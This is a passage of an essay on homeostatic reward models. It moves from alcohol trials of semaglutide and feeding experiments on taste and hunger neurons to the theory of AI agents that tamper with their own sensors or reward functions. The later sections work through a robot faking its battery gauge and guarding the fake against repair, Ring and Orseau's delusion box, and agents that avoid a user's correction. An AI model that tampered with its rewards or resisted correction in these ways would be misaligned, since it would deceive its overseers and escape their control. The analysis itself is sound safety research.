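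In the laboratory, people taking semaglutide drank less and had a lower peak breath alcohol level (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03), and both effects were medium to large. Results outside the laboratory were mixed.

| Outcome | Effect of semaglutide compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Craving | Lower (p = 0.01) |
| Drinks on days when people drank | Fewer (p = 0.04) |
| Heavy drinking days | Larger fall over time (p = 0.04) |
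| Average drinks per day, over all days | No significant difference (p = 0.17) |
| Number of days with any drinking | No difference (p = 0.89) |
| Cigarettes per day, among 13 smokers | Larger fall over time (p = 0.005) |

The laboratory result is less secure than its p-values suggest. Hendershot and colleagues treated people who chose not to drink as missing data, which left 25 of the 48 participants. Random assignment had made the original two groups comparable, but the groups that remained may not have been. People on semaglutide also lost about 5 per cent of their weight, so many could have guessed their treatment, which could have influenced their reports of craving and drinking.

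The drug mainly affected how much people drank once they had started. It did not change whether they drank in the laboratory or how long they waited before starting, and Hendershot and colleagues suggest that it may have made people feel sooner that they'd had enough. An agent with a smaller deficit would also stop sooner, but it should find the first drink less attractive too.

Unmet needs compete in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, so if alcohol relieved a need quite separate from hunger, reducing hunger should make a drink more rewarding. The trial results suggest the opposite, which is what the formula predicts if alcohol and food relieve the same deficit. Alcohol's calories might explain this, but cigarettes have none. The smaller effect on drinking could also come from the hormone acting directly on the reward system or from mild nausea, neither of which requires a shared deficit.

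An earlier trial gives weaker support. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a 2026 review, counts only three published randomised trials of GLP-1 drugs in people with alcohol use disorder. The first tested exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, on 127 patients who wanted treatment, of whom only 58 completed the trial. Exenatide did not reduce drinking overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that it helped patients with obesity, but Hendershot and colleagues found no such pattern with semaglutide. Another 2026 review, *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, reports that exenatide weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum and the septal area. This suggests that the drug acts on the reward system rather than simply making people feel full. In the remaining trial, people drank less on another GLP-1 drug, dulaglutide, than on a placebo.

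Health records suggest a bigger effect. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* followed 83,825 patients with obesity for a year. Those on semaglutide were 50 to 56 per cent less likely than those on other weight-loss drugs to receive a first or repeat diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. However, doctors and patients chose the drug, so the groups may have differed from the start. Larger trials should give a better answer. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, also from 2026, lists a completed 24-week trial of semaglutide tablets with a planned 135 participants, and another that uses weekly injections of 2.4 mg, compared with the 0.5 mg dose that produced the laboratory result in the 2025 trial.

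### How many users become dependent

In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a national survey of US adults to estimate how many people who try an addictive drug become dependent on it. We would expect most to become dependent if access to a reward shortcut were enough to produce addiction.

| Substance | Share of users who ever become dependent | Time after first use by which half of these cases have appeared |
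|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 5 years |

About four in five people who use cocaine never become dependent on it. Other surveys give different figures because their definitions and samples differ. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use* cites studies from Australia, New Zealand and the United States in which one in six or seven people who had ever used cannabis became dependent, nearly twice the share in the table. Hendershot and colleagues give newer estimates that about 29 per cent of US adults have had alcohol use disorder at some time, and 11 per cent in the past year. These figures include mild cases and count non-drinkers in the total, so they aren't directly comparable with the 22.7 per cent. By these estimates, roughly six in ten people who ever had the disorder no longer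 do. Fewer than one in ten people with it report treatment in the past year, so many probably recovered without any.

The survey's finding that most users never become dependent is evidence against the claim that a single contact with a drug is enough to cause dependence. It is much weaker evidence about unlimited access, because the survey counts a person who tried cocaine twice at a party as a user. The 2017 homeostatic model could still be right that almost anyone with long daily access would escalate their use. A better test would compare people who had taken the same amount of a drug over the same period.

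Price and law keep many users well below that level of exposure. Cigarettes are legal and fairly cheap, and a person who smokes 20 a day, at ten puffs each, takes 200 small doses of nicotine. Taking cocaine that often for long requires a great deal of money and some luck in avoiding arrest. This may partly explain why nicotine, which hardly intoxicates anyone, has the highest share in the table. Self-selection probably has the opposite effect. People who try an illegal drug are more likely than others to want its effects or to be in distress, so dependence might be less common if users were a random sample of the population.

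Medicines for Parkinson's disease remove some of this self-selection, since patients take them to treat movement problems and not for pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that up to 45 per cent of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, such as urges to gamble, shop or binge on food. Unmedicated patients are less prone to addictions than other people, so the disease itself is an unlikely cause. More than half of patients don't develop such urges despite steady exposure by prescription, although their brains are not typical and most of the urges aren't for the drug.

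Some patients come to crave L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They don't like the medicine any more than other patients do. Their desire for it can be strongest just after a dose, when a homeostatic model predicts it would be weakest.

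## Feeding experiments in which the body's sensors are misled

Nobody knows for certain which internal variable cocaine changes, so it is hard to compare what a rat senses after a dose with what its body has gained. Food and water are easier to study. Experimenters can deliver calories through a stomach tube so that the animal never tastes them, or use an artificial sweetener to provide a sweet taste without the calories.

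### Taste as an estimate

An animal has to judge food before digesting it. The stomach empties slowly (Aitken, Ly and colleagues, 2023, *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*), so nutrient sensors in the intestine respond late. An animal that relied on them alone could eat several meals before they detected the first. It would also learn badly, because it would do many other things between finding the food and its deficit falling, and any of them might seem to have caused the improvement. Dopamine neurons, however, respond to unexpected food immediately.

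Keramati and Gutkin therefore compute the agent's reward from K̂, an estimate of a portion's effect based on its taste and smell:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The agent's body changes by the portion's true effect, K:

H afterwards = H + K

The estimate could come from evolution or from earlier meals. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable requires the estimate to be unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero.

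The table shows how reward and benefit can separate. As before, drive is the squared deficit, and the agent starts 5 units short.

| Portion | Estimated effect | True effect | Reward | Deficit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units by mouth | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 unit by mouth, 1 by stomach tube | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 units by stomach tube | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A taste worth 2 units, with nothing behind it | 2 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

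### Water and food that bypass the mouth

In 1969 David McFarland trained two groups of thirsty animals to peck a green key for water to drink. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group switched to the yellow key and then slowed down as its thirst eased. The second group never adopted the yellow key, although the water would have relieved its thirst.

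McFarland also divided the water between mouth and tube in different proportions. The animals stopped working after the same total amount, whatever the route. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents did the same, but they responded more slowly when half the water came by tube because each peck brought less reward. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that real animals will take longer to satisfy their thirst when more of the water bypasses the mouth.

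The results for food are less clear. Miller and Kessen reported in 1952 that milk injected into the stomach could reward learning, though milk taken by mouth was a stronger reward. Keramati and Gutkin cite this experiment to support the claim that food isn't rewarding when it bypasses the mouth. But if the animals had estimated the injected milk's benefit as exactly zero, they wouldn't have learned, so the result supports only the weaker claim that food is less rewarding when it bypasses the mouth.

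Garvin Holman found in 1968 why such experiments can mislead. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes how two earlier researchers had apparently trained rats to press a bar for food delivered to the stomach. The liquid diet was refrigerated and ran through a tube in the nose and throat, so the rats could feel the cold. When Holman warmed the diet, or used a tube that avoided the throat, rats were much less likely to press. The few that did press also licked and gnawed the bar and "looked as if they were 'eating' the bar". With a retractable bar, which left little chance to lick, rats didn't press at all. They did press when each infusion came with a weak saccharin solution, which they would not work for on its own.

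Holman concluded that food in the stomach doesn't directly reward pressing but changes the value of whatever the animal feels in its mouth. More recent experiments haven't settled the question. In Ivan de Araujo's laboratory, hungry mice licked a dry, odourless spout to receive infusions of fat into the stomach. They licked more when the fat was dilute and less when it was concentrated, which kept their calorie intake roughly constant. De Araujo and colleagues took this to show that the mice regulated their intake without any sensation from the mouth. Sclafani replies that licking a dry spout also produces sensation in the mouth, as gnawing the bar did for Holman's rats.

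Drugs may be able to reward an action without an accompanying taste. Sclafani also describes a 1976 experiment in which rats that had learned to press for food by mouth began to receive infusions into the stomach instead. Over the next nine sessions, pressing for liquid food declined much as it did for water, but rats that received morphine kept pressing. The liquid food was an eggnog diet, which may have been a poor choice, so this evidence is only suggestive.

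### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin is a problem for Hull's original theory because rats work for it even though it meets no need. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* credits Sheffield, Roby and Campbell with first demonstrating this. The last row of the table gives Keramati and Gutkin's explanation, that the taste is misleading.

If a mistaken estimate were the whole explanation, a well-fed rat should ignore saccharin, because at the setpoint an expected 2 units would earn −4. Yet the same paper reports that hungry and well-fed rats pressed at similar rates across a range of saccharin concentrations. This fits a fixed bonus for sweetness better than a mistaken estimate. In mice, hunger does seem to matter. In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, researchers made well-fed mice drink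 saccharin by switching on neurons that normally become active during hunger. The same neurons partly explained why mice on a restricted diet drank more of it. Sweetness could both earn a fixed bonus and lead the animal to expect calories.

### Neurons that go quiet too early

The neurons in that experiment are AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus, the region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and temperature. They become more active as an animal goes without food. According to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, switching them on makes animals seek food and eat intensely, while silencing them can lead to starvation. Researchers usually record them by engineering the cells to glow more brightly when active and measuring the light through an optical fibre. Direct electrical recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC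 neurons show opposite changes in spiking* also show that AgRP neurons fire much less once mice begin to eat.

In *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (2017), Beutler, Chen and colleagues put chocolate in a cage where hungry mice could see and smell it but not eat it. After five minutes, the light from the hunger neurons was 20 per cent below its starting level, but after twenty minutes it was only 7 per cent below. When the mice could eat the chocolate, the light fell by 29 per cent in the first five minutes and was still 25 per cent below its starting level at twenty minutes.

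Food infused straight into the stomach also quietened the neurons, and the effect lasted. Sugar, fat and protein all worked, and more calories reduced the neurons' activity further. Infusions of water or the calorie-free sweetener sucralose had almost no effect. So the neurons respond to a fast signal from the senses and a slower one from the gut, and they stay quiet only if the gut signal arrives.

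*Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*, from Neuroscience News, describes how a University of Pennsylvania team separated these signals with a strawberry-flavoured gel. The sight and smell of the gel had no effect on mice that had never encountered it. Eating a calorie-free version quietened their hunger neurons for about 200 seconds, and this effect shrank with repetition. The mice then ate a version with calories, which kept the neurons quiet. The next time they encountered that gel, the neurons quietened before the mice ate any, so one meal had taught them to associate the flavour with calories. When the team switched other mice from the caloric gel to the calorie-free one, their neurons quietened in anticipation but became active again after about 200 seconds.

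The early fall in these neurons' activity looks more like a forecast of the calories to come than a measure of the deficit, which makes it closer to K̂ than to the state of the body. If the neurons did measure the deficit, the smell of chocolate would act as a false signal of a full stomach. Drive would collapse at the first smell, so eating would have little left to reduce and should bring hardly any reward. Beutler and colleagues also found that mice whose neurons quietened more at the sight of food went on to eat more. The work on NPY suggests that the mouse keeps eating after the neurons quieten because they leave behind a chemical signal that outlasts their activity.

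Taste also affects when a meal ends. Aitken and colleagues found that activity in the hunger neurons dipped further each time a mouse had a bout of licking at sweet or fatty liquids. Sucralose also produced these dips, as did silicone oil, which feels like fat but has no calories. When the team used brief flashes of light to cancel the dips, the mice had about 27 bouts of licking instead of 17. The same number of flashes at random moments had no significant effect.

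In Keramati and Gutkin's account of satiation, only the actual effect of food can end a meal. McFarland's results support this account for water, but the evidence for food complicates it. Aitken and colleagues cite evidence that a meal satisfies more when it passes through the mouth, and that people on feeding tubes report having to chew food to fully satisfy their hunger, even if they never swallow it. Taste therefore seems to affect both the animal's estimate of the food and its sense of its own state, so a sweetener could distort both.

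### Sucralose in people

In people, researchers have to rely on hypothalamic blood flow, which reflects the combined activity of many cell types. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation in individuals* (2025), Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues gave 75 young adults water, 75 grams of sugar in water, and an equally sweet sucralose drink on separate occasions. Blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after sugar (p < 0.018) or water (p < 0.019). Sugar, unlike sucralose, raised blood glucose, and larger rises were associated with lower blood flow in the medial hypothalamus.

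Chakravartti and colleagues treat higher blood flow in this region as a marker of hunger. On that reading, sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories, left participants hungrier than water did. But the participants rated themselves no hungrier after sucralose than after water, though hungrier than after sugar, which is what one would expect if sucralose simply failed to feed them.

A 2026 crossover trial, *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, found no significant differences in hypothalamic blood flow between its drinks, and appetite changed by similar amounts after each. The sugar drink contained only 25 grams of sugar, which might explain why it had no detectable effect. The low dose can't explain why the sweeteners didn't differ from water, though the trial used stevia and allulose rather than sucralose alone. Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues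 (2026) tested another sweetener mixture in *Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers* and describe the evidence that sweeteners impair appetite regulation as unclear. The animal recordings are much stronger evidence that taste can mislead the brain about food.

### Eating past the setpoint

An inflated estimate makes food attractive to a hungry animal, but it can't explain why people eat when they're full. In the model, it can make the agent stop eating too early. Suppose each portion contains 2 units but tastes like 4, and the agent starts 4 units short of the setpoint. The first portion earns a reward of 16 and leaves a true deficit of 2. The agent expects the second portion to take it 2 units past the setpoint, which would earn no reward, so it may well stop while still underfed. With an accurate estimate, it would eat both portions and reach the setpoint.

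Keramati and Gutkin's fixed bonus for very palatable food, T, can explain it, because it doesn't depend on need:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

There is evidence that stimulating certain opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens makes animals eat more, especially fatty food, and that stimulating reward circuits can prolong eating well after the body has enough energy.

In one simulation, agents started 50 units below the setpoint. Agents given ordinary food ate until they reached the setpoint and stayed there. Agents given palatable food of equal calorie content ate more and settled above it. Agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the palatable one and also settled above the setpoint.

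When drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, adding a bonus T to a portion of size K has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T / 2K. If a 2-unit portion carries a bonus of 6, the shift is 1.5 units. An agent already at its setpoint would normally lose 4 in reward by eating the portion, but with the bonus it gains 2. It stops eating only when it is more than half a unit above the setpoint and eats again once its stores fall below that level, so its internal state swings between 0.5 and 2.5 units too high.

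*Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* compared how much female mice on a high-fat diet ate with and without access to chocolate. Normal mice ate 16 kilocalories a day without chocolate and 18 with it. Mice lacking the TRPM5 gene, which taste cells need to signal sweetness, ate 13 kilocalories a day whether or not they had chocolate. Taste therefore seems to account for the extra eating, although the missing gene may have affected more than taste, since the mice without it also handled glucose better.

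### How the body checks the estimate

*Dietary sugars*, a review, describes mice that couldn't taste sugar because they lacked TRPM5. They still developed a strong preference for sugar solutions from the calories alone, and sugar still released dopamine in their ventral striatum. These results count against the claim that reward depends on taste, but they are what we would expect if a signal from the gut can teach the animal which other sensations predict nourishment.

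In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, researchers gave such mice sugar on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. The two control groups later chose the sugar side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Mice that also lacked melanin-concentrating hormone neurons chose it 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Only one of the two comparisons was significant by the usual standard (p < 0.045 and p < 0.099), but the result suggests that information about calories reaches the reward system through these neurons.

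Holman had already shown that rats use such information to revise the value of a taste. He gave hungry rats one flavour of saccharin followed by eggnog through a stomach tube, and on other days a second flavour followed by water through the tube. When the rats could choose between the flavours without infusions, the one paired with eggnog made up about 65 per cent of what they drank in the first 20 minutes, after which the preference faded.

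The same process can bring an inflated estimate down. If the agent compares its estimate with a later measurement of the true effect, it can correct a fraction of the difference each time:

K̂ ← K̂ + η (K − K̂)

In the table's last row, K̂ is 2 and K is zero. If the agent corrects a tenth of the error in K̂ after each sip and its deficit stays at 5, the reward drops from 16 to about 6.5 after ten sips and to less than 1 after thirty. Keramati and Gutkin accept that animals can update their estimates in this way, and cite work by Beeler and colleagues in which a taste separated from its nutrition did not stay rewarding.

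Real correction can be much slower. Sclafani's own laboratory infused a carbohydrate into rats' stomachs while they drank one flavour, and the rats came to choose that flavour 96 per cent of the time. They still preferred it after 4 to 40 days of tests without the carbohydrate. Rats offered saccharin and cocaine likewise kept choosing the saccharin over many sessions, although no calories ever followed. Either a sweet taste carries an estimate of what the food contains that experience hardly changes, or it carries a bonus that correction can't remove because the animal hasn't made a mistake about the contents.

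Correction requires a second signal that the taste can't alter, that measures the right thing, and that arrives while the agent can still connect it with the food. The gut's signal only partly measures the right thing, because a glucose sensor there also responds to MDG, a sweet, calorie-free imitation of glucose. Aitken and colleagues found that drinking MDG lowered the activity of the hunger neurons over a whole session, by an amount between the falls for sucralose and sugar. Sclafani describes mice that learned to prefer a flavour paired with a calorie-free imitation of glucose in the stomach, but not one paired with fructose, which contains calories. If the gut's signal reads 1 unit when the true effect is zero, the estimate in the worked example settles at 1, and every sip continues to earn 9.

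The fructose results also show that the hunger neurons can't be the only source of correction. In Beutler and colleagues' experiments, fructose in the stomach quietened these neurons about as much as glucose did. Sclafani's mice still didn't learn to like the fructose flavour, so quietening the neurons isn't enough to teach a flavour preference. The neurons may still contribute, because Nyema, McKnight and colleagues, in *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals*, link their activity to learning which flavours bring nutrients.

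Drugs and diet can interfere with the second signal as well. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that drugs that mimic incretins, a group of gut hormones, inhibit the hunger neurons in mice. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, these neurons responded less to fat in obese mice, and this reduced response persisted. An animal in that condition has a weaker check on its estimate of fatty food, whose taste is often the most likely to make it eat past the setpoint.

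## What an ideal agent would do with access to its own sensors

A robot that can write to its own battery gauge could choose what the gauge shows, whereas an animal that drinks a sweetener can't control the signal from its tongue. We can work out mathematically whether an ideal agent would gain by changing its gauge. An ideal agent correctly predicts the results of every plan and picks the one with the highest return (the discounted sum of its rewards). Real agents learn by trial and error and may never find the best plan, so results about ideal agents show which plans earn the highest return under a given reward but don't predict what a particular robot will do.

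### The ceiling on homeostatic reward

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. Over three steps, an agent with homeostatic reward collects:

return = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)

Every drive except the first and last appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted in full at the end of one step and added back at a discount at the start of the next, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

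return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

Longer episodes follow the same pattern. For T steps:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the drives in between) − γᵀ⁻¹ × final drive

In an endless run, the final term shrinks to zero. Keramati and Gutkin derived the identity for paths that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the version with the final term and uses it to interpret a training experiment in which agents could reset their own needs.

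The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the drives that follow, which is why seeking homeostatic reward keeps it close to its setpoint. The identity also limits the return to at most D₀, because drive is never negative. Metoyer points out that resetting a need to zero can't raise the return above D₀, because zero is an ordinary value of drive.

The final term represents the effect of the final drive lasting forever, which would reduce the return by exactly γᵀ⁻¹ times the drive's size. Ending an episode therefore reduces the agent's return by as much as staying at its last drive forever.

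Tampering yields far more when rewards have no such ceiling. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. Africa and Ting prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an ideal agent always tampers if tampering always gives 1 and honest work gives at most some lower amount. If honest work gives 0.8 a step and the discount factor is 0.9, tampering forever returns 10 and working honestly forever returns 8. With a factor of 0.99, the returns are 100 and 80, so the advantage of tampering grows as the agent becomes more patient. With homeostatic reward, an agent that fakes a perfect reading receives D₀ once and nothing afterwards.

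The ceiling holds only if each step starts from the same drive at which the last one ended, because otherwise the terms don't cancel. Keramati and Gutkin's model of taste violates this condition when the taste is misleading. In the earlier saccharin example, every sip earned a reward of 16 but left the deficit unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no correction, endless sips would return 160, even though the starting drive was 25.

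### A robot that can fake its battery gauge

Each D in the derivation is a number that the agent's program has to calculate from sensor readings, so the body itself doesn't appear in the derivation. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent observes its internal state fully, and they leave noisy observation to future work. For a robot, then, the theorem guarantees stable readings, which mean a stable body only as long as they are accurate.

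An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A robot's battery is at 60 out of 100, loses 5 at every step and is dead at 0. Drive is the shortfall from 100, divided by 100, so it starts at 0.40. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot can walk to a charger two steps away, recharge fully in one more step and stay plugged in. It can also spend one step making the gauge read "full" permanently.

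If the robot walks to the charger, it loses 0.05 on each of the two steps and then gains 0.50 from the recharge:

return = −0.05 − 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.50 = 0.31

If the robot fakes the battery reading, its drive immediately falls from 0.40 to zero, giving a return of 0.40. It then does nothing, and its battery dies after 12 steps. The robot loses no reward by dying, because the last reading was "full" and the formula treats the battery as if it had stayed full forever. With an accurate gauge, a robot that stood still until its battery died would get a return of −0.36.

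| Plan | Return | Return with a bonus b for every step alive |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the charger and recharge | 0.31 | 0.31 + 10b |
| Fake the reading and do nothing else | 0.40 | 0.40 + 7.18b |
| Fake the reading, then recharge anyway | 0.40 | 0.40 + 10b |
| Do nothing, with an honest gauge | −0.36 | −0.36 + 7.18b |

No honest plan could earn more than the fake, which earns the whole of D₀. An honest plan falls short by (1 − γ) times the discounted drive that the agent still has to go through. Here the shortfall is 0.09. If the charger were eight steps away, the honest return would fall to 0.06 and the advantage of faking would grow to 0.34. If the charger were two steps away and the discount factor were 0.99, the advantage would be less than 0.01. Faking has an advantage only because the agent discounts future reward, but without discounting the agent would have no reason to recharge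 sooner rather than later.

An obvious fix is to reward the robot for staying alive, with a bonus b at every step until its battery dies. A robot that lives forever collects b × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10b, and one that dies after 12 steps collects about 7.18b. Recharging now beats faking and dying if the difference, 2.82b, is more than the 0.09 advantage that faking had without the bonus, so b must exceed about 0.032.

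But the robot could fake the gauge reading and still recharge, using some other clue to its true charge, such as the number of steps since it last plugged in or the speed of its motors. With a bonus of 0.05, honest recharging returns 0.81, faking and dying returns 0.76, and faking and recharging returns 0.90. The combined plan beats honest recharging by 0.09 however large the bonus is, so valuing survival doesn't protect the sensor, even though it protects the robot's body.

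The bonus works only because an agent stops collecting it when it dies. In an endless run, adding the same amount to every reward normally changes no decisions, since every plan gains equally. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions, and proves that for an ideal agent this is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards can't be negative, but will seek it if they are all negative.

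A homeostatic robot can end up in the second situation. If there is no charger and the gauge is accurate, it receives a reward of −0.05 at every step, for a total of −0.36 by the time its battery dies. If it could switch itself off at once for a reward of zero, it would. A bonus above 0.05 per step would make staying on the better choice. So would a rule that treated switching off as a drop to zero charge, since the robot would then immediately receive a reward of −0.60 for switching off.

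Martin and colleagues also found that an ideal agent that has to learn about its environment becomes more and more confident that it will survive, however dangerous the environment is, because it has never observed its own death. It can still expect death from actions it hasn't taken. A living bonus relies on such expectations, because a robot can't learn from its own experience that a flat battery is fatal.

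### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

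Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends the box a small program that can change the world's output before the agent observes it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They compared four agents with different aims.

| Agent | What it values | Expected use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Shows itself the maximum reward |
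| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, as soon as possible | Shows itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible explanations of the world | Does not use it consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the delusion box because a program it wrote itself can't teach it anything about the outside world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they lose sight of the real environment. The reinforcement-learning agent can alter its reward and leave its other inputs unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a person, keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

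The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it expects r in a world with a box and, at the very most, 1 in a world without one:

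expected reward without the box ≤ P × r + (1 − P)

The box is the better choice once P exceeds this, which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r). An agent with an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of having one, and an agent with an average of 0.9 by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Both may start sooner, because the estimate tends to overstate the reward for honest behaviour.

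The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If a single false observation would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1 in 512.

Ring and Orseau's threshold doesn't apply directly to homeostatic reward, which can be negative and has a ceiling on its total. The battery robot has its own threshold when it isn't sure whether a command will fake the gauge. Going straight to the charger returns 0.31. Trying the command first returns 0.40 if it works and about 0.27 if it fails, because the robot wastes a step before recharging. Without a bonus, the robot should therefore try the command if it has more than about a one-in-three chance of working.

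The agents so far can't die, but in the second half of the paper the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They expect it to avoid the box, because it needs accurate information about threats to its program and the box provides none. An exception would be an environment that rewrites any agent that doesn't use the box.

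The survival agent in Ring and Orseau's set-up can't fake its own survival, because its program reaches it by a route that bypasses the box. A robot may lack this advantage. If it judged its survival by a sensor, it could fake that sensor too. The living bonus in the battery example avoids this problem because it requires no measurement, only that the robot is still running.

Ring and Orseau also argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can turn into a survival agent. In their example, the only threat is that the environment replaces the agent with a simple program that always sets its reward to zero. The box can change the reward without hiding the true state of the world. Once the agent has set its reward to 1, it can lose reward only by being replaced, so it values exactly what the survival agent values. The battery robot that fakes its gauge and still recharges is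 in a similar position. It would also have a reason to guard the false gauge, because if an engineer repaired it while the true charge was 60, the robot's drive would jump from zero to 0.40.

Much of this is informal. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They argue for the equivalence with the survival agent only in a special case, where there are two possible programs and the agent already knows its environment. They call it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly. They also assume that the agent can program the box freely, but a real robot would have to discover how to tamper with its gauge, and the attempt might go wrong.

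### Changing the reward function or its input

An agent can corrupt its reward by changing how the reward is calculated or the information used to calculate it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call these reward-function tampering and input tampering. In one of their examples of input tampering, an imaginary self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. They count the rats with electrodes as a case of reward-function tampering.

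Faking a battery gauge is input tampering, and so is resetting a need to zero, as Metoyer notes. Changing a setpoint is function tampering, because the setpoint is a parameter of the reward formula. The ceiling of D₀ protects only against input tampering, since a robot that could rewrite the formula could give itself a reward of 1 at every step.

Changing the setpoint alone can remove the ceiling on reward. Suppose drive is the distance from the setpoint in either direction, and the program measures each change in drive using the current setpoint. A robot could set the setpoint to 0 while its battery drains and to 100 while it charges, and earn reward in both cases. The ceiling returns if the program also subtracts reward for any rise in drive caused by moving the setpoint.

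Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function initially, and mistakenly, rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ideal agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

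One remedy, which has been traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, is to judge every plan by the current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Suppose the battery robot considers making its setpoint follow the charge down to zero. This plan returns 0.40 when judged by the changing setpoint but −0.36 when judged by the present setpoint of 100, so under this remedy the robot goes to the charger.

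Such an agent may still resist correction. If it foresees that it will later follow whatever reward function it has at that time, it has a reason to preserve its current one, so in the grid world it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent can instead plan as if its current function will govern all its future actions, even though it will actually follow the updated one. It then has no reason to protect or change the function, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

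*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws a similar distinction between "realistic" agents, which resist changes to themselves, and "ignorant" agents, which are indifferent to such changes and may therefore damage themselves. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

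The remedy also depends on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It reveals nothing about what will happen next. If the user's corrections contained useful information, an agent that plans around future changes might provoke one in order to learn from it. An agent that ignores future changes doesn't need this assumption.
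- It judges the state of the world and not the reward function itself.

A more basic limitation for a homeostatic agent is that the robot's present reward function takes the gauge reading as its input. A plan to fake the gauge still returns 0.40 when the robot judges it by that function, so input tampering needs a separate remedy. Ring and Orseau likewise note that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

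### Valuing the state and not the reading

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy for sensor tampering in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, and its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) applies to the state of the world in that model, so the agent gains nothing by making its observations look good.

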